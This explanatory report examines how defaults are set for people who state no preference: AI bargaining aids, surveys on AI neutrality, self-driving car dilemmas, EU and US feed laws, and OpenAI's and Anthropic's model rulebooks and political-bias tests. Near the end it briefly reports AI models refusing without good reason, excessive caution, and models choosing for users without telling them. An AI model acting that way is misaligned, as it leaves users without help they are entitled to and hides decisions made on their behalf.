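- A **delegate** made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could also move without help on any turn. Afterwards, 107 players (44%) said they would prefer the adviser in a future game, 47 the delegate and 37 the coach, while 52 wanted none of them.

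The delegate produced the best results. Earlier groups without AI had earned 54% of the highest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate raised that share by about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the coach and 1 for the adviser. Zhu and colleagues think players with an adviser or a coach filtered out good proposals. In games with the adviser, accepted trades that began with an AI suggestion created more value than trades players came up with themselves, but players often ignored or changed the suggestions.

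The evidence for the delegate's advantage is tentative. The advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help, and the groups without AI came from a previous experiment. Players had 60 seconds per turn and waited about 10 seconds for the model, which left less time to consider advice. Players also weren't told that the model bargained better than people do, so some might have chosen the delegate if they had known.

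One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control", and another preferred the delegate because someone else made the decision. A designer who makes the delegate the default because it earns more treats control as worth less than the extra money. Choosing the adviser because it is popular means accepting lower earnings, including for people who don't prefer it. Trades that players proposed without help also created more value in games with the delegate, so one player's preference for control can reduce the other two players' earnings.

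### What people mean by "neutral"

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI language model should always behave. The answers come from PRISM, an existing survey of English-speaking online workers, and average 40 words. One researcher read every answer and recorded which values it mentioned and whether the person wanted or rejected them. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two agreed moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

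Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Influence was the most rejected trait, with about 18% of respondents (265 people) opposing an AI that tries to influence its users and 12 people wanting one. This category also includes complaints about bias, so the 18% doesn't measure opposition to persuasion alone. Most of the other respondents didn't mention influence, and more of them might have objected if asked directly.

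Some people who opposed influence wanted the AI to leave decisions to the user. Others asked for it to be "neutral", "unbiased" or "objective", but they disagreed about which biases to remove. One complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another of a "woke/liberal" one. Adjusting a model to satisfy the first person may make it look more biased to the second.

Requests for truthfulness had a similar problem. Some respondents wanted facts backed by expert consensus, some wanted several worldviews to receive equal weight, and others wanted unpopular views without "political correctness". If a user asked whether a vaccine is safe, an answer based on expert consensus would mention fringe objections briefly or not at all, while one that weighted worldviews equally might give them half the space. Each answer would seem neutral to the respondents who wanted that approach and slanted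 to some of the others.

Many respondents wrote conditional rules, for example that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can't capture such conditions. In that method, people pick the better of two answers, and developers train the model on a single score learned from those picks. The score doesn't record whether someone meant a preference as a fixed rule or as a starting point.

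### The car that stays in its lane

Surveys are more useful when they offer concrete alternatives. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked people what a self-driving car should do when a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of it. The car can brake in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and risk hitting a bystander on the sidewalk.

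According to the Society for Risk Analysis' press release *To crash or swerve?* (2018), the 872 people in the first experiment read that the chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some read that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, and others that the car couldn't estimate it. When both risks were 50%, people still found staying more acceptable than swerving. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, about 70% wanted the car to stay. Kahl (2021) notes in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* that, with that risk unknown, people preferred staying even when the pedestrian faced an 80% risk, but only if the car, not a human, was driving.

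If the unknown risk is treated as 50%, staying on course, with its 80% risk, means an expected 0.8 collisions, and swerving means 0.5. People were therefore willing to accept a default that doesn't minimize expected harm. They had some good reasons, since braking in a straight line is easier to control, follows the ordinary rules of driving, and doesn't require the car to know anything about the sidewalk.

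The second experiment, with 766 people, tested how people judge the default after an accident. If the car had stayed in its lane, their views about what it should have done were the same whether or not it hit someone. If it had swerved, about 40% favored swerving when it hit no one, but fewer than 20% did when there was a collision. A carmaker that wants to avoid public anger therefore has a clear reason to program the car to stay in its lane. People's leniency toward staying could also keep a bad default in place, because they would be slow to blame it for the harm it causes.

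Staying in the lane also involves an action, since the car brakes hard. It doesn't settle how the car should drive the rest of the time. Krügel and Uhl point out in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* that every maneuver shifts risk between road users. For example, a car that moves left to give a cyclist more room comes closer to oncoming traffic. In their experiment with almost 11,000 people in eight countries, the vast majority in each country rejected simply minimizing the chance of an accident.

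### How the question changes the answer

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it couldn't save everyone. Participants had to pick one of two outcomes, and their choices implied that cars should favor women over men and the young over the old. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran a simpler version with American and British participants. Among those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women. Another group could also answer that the car should treat men and women equally, and 97.9% of them gave that answer.

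Awad and colleagues, who had run the Moral Machine, objected in a reply printed with the paper that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third didn't. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe equal treatment just as accurately, but that fewer people would choose it. Bigman and Gray had also tried a version in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features, and support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

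Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that "treat them equally" is an incomplete instruction for a car, because it rules out using someone's age or sex but doesn't include a rule for choosing. They gave 102 people a third option that stated such a rule. People chose it 76% of the time when the rule was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternating between victims. The higher figure for inaction fits the preference for staying in the lane, though the study involved certain deaths rather than risks, and nobody chose between the three rules directly.

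Support for ignoring age fell across the three wordings:

| Third option when the car must hit a child or an elderly person | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally | 77% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 61% |
| Follow a stated rule (average of inaction, random choice and alternation) | 41% |

The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole drop. But a regulator could cite the first row as evidence that most people want cars to ignore age, or the last row as evidence that most people want cars to save the child.

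A survey can have a default of its own. Awad and colleagues also let Moral Machine users state their priorities by moving nine sliders, each of which started at an estimate based on the user's earlier answers. Of the users who saw the sliders, 585,531 (more than 99%) moved at least one. But only about a third moved the slider that was adjusted least, and the others may have agreed with the estimate or simply left it alone. The researchers therefore also reported results for each slider among the people who had moved it, and the pattern was much the same.

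### Majorities and minorities

Even a perfectly worded survey would not settle how an assistant should treat people who don't share the majority's preference. Suppose 100 travelers regularly ask an assistant for a train to Paris without saying which, and 60 prefer the evening train while 40 prefer the dawn train. If the assistant always books the evening train, it is right for 60 people, but the same 40 get the wrong train every time. If it instead picks at random, with a 60% chance of the evening train and a 40% chance of the dawn train, it is right for only 52 people on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), but those who want the dawn train get it on 40% of their trips.

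The majority may also care less about the choice than the minority does. If the wrong train costs each of the 60 evening travelers the equivalent of €5 and each of the 40 dawn travelers €20, always booking the evening train costs the group €800 per trip, while always booking the dawn train costs €300. A default that follows the majority is procedurally neutral because it counts each person once, regardless of how much the wrong train costs them, but its effects on them are not neutral.

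The same problem arises with how human an assistant should seem. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data, 131 people wanted an AI that acts like a human, 76 didn't, 22 had mixed views and the rest didn't mention it. If a developer follows the larger group, the people who find such behavior "very creepy" have to ask for something else, and they may not know they can.

Predicting each user's choice separately would reduce the need for a majority rule, but the predictions are worse for some people than for others. Ellis and Huang included questions that test for a well-known inconsistency. In an example with invented prizes, a person might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice offers the same prizes as the first at a quarter of the probability, so standard economic theory says her preference shouldn't change. For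 each additional pattern of this kind in a person's choices, the agent that used past choices was 2.6 percentage points less accurate, and the one that used instructions was 4.1 points less accurate. The agent's developer would also have to decide whether to reproduce such inconsistencies or correct them. The standard of "what she would have chosen" favors reproducing them, even if she would call them mistakes.

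## Feed laws and developers' rules that set a default

Lawmakers and AI companies also write rules for what people get when they state no preference. Recent laws on social media favor feeds that use little personal data. AI companies mostly tell their models to make a sensible guess, and to do nothing only in a few extreme cases.

### An option without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act places extra duties on the largest online platforms and search engines. Under one of these duties, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, companies must offer a version of every recommender system that works without profiling. In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict her interests.

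The unprofiled option that Article 38 requires doesn't have to be chronological. It could show the newest posts first or give everyone the same list of the country's most-viewed posts. The article also doesn't require platforms to make this option the default, so they can start every user on a profiled feed. Under Article 27(3), a platform with several options must let people change their choice at any time, through a control that is "directly and easily accessible". Article 25 bans manipulative interface designs, often called dark patterns.

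### A choice that kept resetting

Facebook and Instagram already had an unprofiled feed when the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued their owner, Meta, in September 2025. Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta hid this feed behind a logo, and that people who used it lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them.

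The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. Meta's apps reset a user's choice of an unprofiled feed, including when the user moved to another section of the app. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, explains that the court considered this reset a dark pattern because making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, quotes the court's reasoning that choosing the unprofiled feed takes an active step, so merely moving around the app can't count as a deliberate decision to undo that choice.

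Suppose a woman opens Instagram eight times a day and always wants the newest posts first. With the reset, she has to choose that feed 56 times a week. If she remembers three times out of four, she gets the profiled feed in 14 of those sessions. Someone inferring her preferences from Meta's records would then think she likes the profiled feed a quarter of the time, although she never picked it.

The court ordered Meta to keep each user's choice and make the option without profiling easy to reach, or pay €100,000 a day up to €5 million. Meta appealed and asked for more time, arguing that the changes affected the core of its systems and needed approval from Apple and Google. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) extended the original two-week deadline to 31 December.

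Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait until mid-March. It stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the Act in this appeal, but said it would contest the finding in full proceedings. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50.

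Bits of Freedom did not win every point. The appeal judges thought Instagram users would recognize a small downward arrow as a menu, and they did not rule on the missing features because the group had made no claim based on that complaint. According to Fabbri, Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, has made a similar complaint about YouTube, calling its unprofiled option "counter-intuitive and difficult to access".

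The Dutch ruling helps people who choose a feed, but everyone else still starts with the profiled one. A New York law changes the default feed for minors.

| | Feed if nobody chooses | What it takes to change it for good |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram before the ruling | Profiled | Impossible, because the apps reset the choice |
| The same apps in the Netherlands since January 2026 | Profiled | The user picks another feed once |
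| Minors in New York, from January 2027 | Not personalized | A parent gives verifiable consent |

The gap between the second and third rows could be large, because so many employees kept whatever pension default they were given. Fabbri asks whether people will use the extra control. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3) by July 2026. It has sought outside experts to study, among other things, how often users switch to an unprofiled feed.

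### Feeds for minors in New York and California

The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023), which became law in 2024, bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Under the bill, a feed is addictive if the platform selects or orders users' posts using "information associated with the user or the user's device", unless an exception applies. The definition does not depend on whether the feed is medically addictive or how long it holds people's attention.

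The attorney general's final rules, released on 28 July 2026, keep that approach. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* reports that they cover information persistently associated with a user or device, and a user's earlier interactions with other people's posts. They apply to platforms whose monthly active users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds over any six-month period. According to Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline*, minors will by default see posts from accounts they follow or select, in a set sequence such as chronological order.

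The table applies the definition and its exceptions to six ways of choosing posts.

| How the platform chooses or orders posts | Does a minor need a parent's consent? |
|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | No |
| Followed accounts, ordered by what she will probably click | Yes |
| Strangers' posts that resemble ones she has watched | Yes |
| Results of a search she typed | No |
| The next video in one creator's series | No |
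| The day's most-liked posts, with the same list for everyone | Apparently not |

The feed in the last row ranks posts by everyone's engagement rather than hers. Such a list could be very absorbing, and it would favor accounts that are already popular. The law thus treats personalization as the departure from normal and does not restrict other kinds of optimization. The bill was written with chronological feeds in mind, though. Its statement of intent names them as an example of what minors could still see, so that children keep "all the core benefits of social media".

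California's SB 976 uses a similar definition. MediaPost's *Tech Group Presses To Block Calif. Restrictions On Social Media Feeds* summarizes it as a ban on algorithmically recommending posts to minors without their parents' consent. As enacted, the law at first applies only where a platform knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, platforms must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before showing a personalized feed, and the state's attorney general must write regulations on how they check.

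Both laws face challenges in court. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued first in California. According to Daily Journal's *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized feed ban* (2025), in September 2025 a federal appeals court largely upheld a ruling against NetChoice and held that the group could not bring this challenge on its members' behalf. TikTok, Meta and Google each filed its own suit on 13 November 2025.

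New York's social media feed rules take effect on 25 January 2027. *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) reports that NetChoice asked a federal court on 23 November 2026 to stop the state from enforcing them.

### Privacy, spam and relevance

Supporters of these rules object to the data that personalized feeds use. The New York bill says platforms track conduct users may not be aware of, such as how long they look at a post. A chronological feed needs only a list of followed accounts and the time of each post. But a platform that gives personalized feeds only to adults has to find out who is an adult. NetChoice argues that this burdens the privacy of adults who want to keep their personalized feeds. New York's rules address this by requiring at least one age check that works without a government ID and by restricting what companies do with the information. Article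 38 avoids the problem because it gives people of every age the same option.

Outsiders can also check a fixed order more easily than a personalized ranking, for which they may need the company's data and models. Checking the order would still not reveal any bias in the list of followed accounts.

Critics expect a fixed order to bring more spam, and the leaked Facebook test that Dean Eckles described to US senators supports them. New York's bill lets platforms restrict, in good faith, material they consider obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". That is a sensible answer to spam, but it restores some of the discretion that a fixed order was meant to remove, because the company decides what is objectionable.

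The two sides also read the same evidence on relevance differently. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, people with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. A company can take this as a sign that the posts were less interesting. The New York bill was justified on the grounds that personalized feeds make young people spend more time online than they otherwise would, so its supporters would count the drop as a success. NetChoice adds that minors may lose information they would otherwise have seen. The state can reply that minors can still search and follow accounts, though they can't search for something they have never heard of.

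Both sides also claim to be defending parents. "New York doesn't need to replace parents," a NetChoice vice president said in *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*. The state points out that parents can consent to a personalized feed. The law mainly changes which parents have to act. Until now, a parent who dislikes the personalized feed has had to find a setting or take away the phone. Under the new rules, a parent who likes it will have to go through verification, and many who have no strong view will probably do nothing.

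### Whose speech is a ranking?

The free-speech objection would apply even if a chronological feed were better for teenagers. In its complaint against California, Meta (2025) argues that its "expressive choices" affect all its feeds and that the law stops it from curating other people's posts for users aged 13 to 17. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the US Supreme Court treated a platform's edited compilations of posts as protected expression. The California attorney general's office told Courthouse News that SB 976 "does not regulate speech" and described the platforms as custom-made to keep children looking at the screen.

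The *Moody* decision does not rule out this reply, because the justices said they were not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online, without regard to the platform's own content standards. The answer may therefore depend on how a particular ranking works. If it promotes posts that Meta considers valuable, it resembles an editor's selection, and Meta can hardly say that it simply follows what users want. Meta can say that about a ranking that only predicts clicks, but then it has a weaker claim to be expressing anything.

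California and New York have not taken a neutral position either. They restrict personalized feeds because they think those feeds harm children, and many people share that view. Their default is procedurally neutral among the posts in a minor's feed, but justifying it depends on a judgment about how children should spend their time.

Bits of Freedom is mainly concerned about power. Its spokesperson called it "absolutely unacceptable" that a handful of American billionaires determine how people see the world. The Dutch ruling addresses this by giving each user a lasting choice, without requiring anyone to decide that a newest-first feed is better. Companies that publish rules for AI models also rely on defaults that people can change, but those rules have to cover far more situations than the order of a feed.

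### Defaults in OpenAI's and Anthropic's rulebooks

The December 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Many of the other rules are defaults. Users can override some by asking, and hints in the context can override others. OpenAI says these defaults are helpful in many cases but won't suit everyone.

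When an instruction leaves something out, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, just as one would weigh a €40 mistake against a €3 question about a train. If the stakes are low, the model should proceed without asking and state its assumptions where that helps.

Anthropic calls its rulebook for Claude a constitution, and the version it published in January 2026 relies more on judgment. Businesses that build products on Claude can change its defaults, and users can change them further within the limits the business sets. If a business's instructions don't cover a request, Claude should lean toward helping, within the spirit of those instructions. During long tasks, waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for a way to ask without stopping, or make choices that people can see and reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth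 the delay just before a destructive action, according to the constitution.

The two documents give refusal a similar role. The Spec tells the model to default to inaction when two of OpenAI's top-level rules conflict. Anthropic's constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties, and says Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing. It adds that refusing is not automatically safe in other respects and that excessive caution has real downsides.

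Inaction works as a fallback here because the rules at this level are nearly all prohibitions. Someone who does nothing cannot break a rule against building a weapon. If the rules also included a duty, such as warning a person in danger, doing nothing could break it, and the model would need another way to resolve conflicts. The fallback therefore doesn't extend to every choice. If a traveler must be in Paris on Friday and an assistant books nothing without telling her, it would have failed her under both rulebooks.

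These statements describe what the companies want. The shopping experiments and the questions about incomplete preferences show that models can choose for the user without telling them.

### How the companies measure political even-handedness

Under both rulebooks, models should stay close to neutral on politics. OpenAI wants its models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant positions on a contested question fairly. Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, and wants it to use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Neither company wants balance on questions where the evidence is clear, such as whether the Earth is round.

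In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It asked about each topic in five ways, from a charged liberal version through a neutral one to a charged conservative version. An AI grader then looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- echoing and amplifying her political slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are relevant
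- declining to discuss a political question without good reason

In this test, an answer is neutral if it has none of these faults. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors, and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That percentage is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

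Anthropic's test, published a month later, compares a model's answers with each other. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair contains the same kind of request from opposite political sides. If a model writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it fails that pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

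Neutrality here means that the model treats the two requests equally, however well or badly it handles them. A model that refused both would meet this standard, so Anthropic counts refusals separately. Anthropic also records how often answers acknowledge opposing views.

The two standards can disagree about the same model. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favor of a carbon tax, another asks for one against it, and the model writes two equally passionate essays. Anthropic's comparison finds no difference between them. Under OpenAI's list, the result depends on whether the model amplified each user's slant or simply wrote the essay she asked for. Suppose instead that the model adds a warning about weak evidence to only one of the essays. Anthropic's comparison would count that against the model, even if the evidence on that side were weaker.

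Both companies used AI models as graders and concentrated on American politics. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition or measure. The pairs also limit the range of opinion tested. A model could treat Democratic and Republican positions on health insurance identically and never mention a system in which the state owns the hospitals. An American grader might not notice the omission, but in Britain, where the state already runs most hospitals, the model's answers would leave out the status quo.
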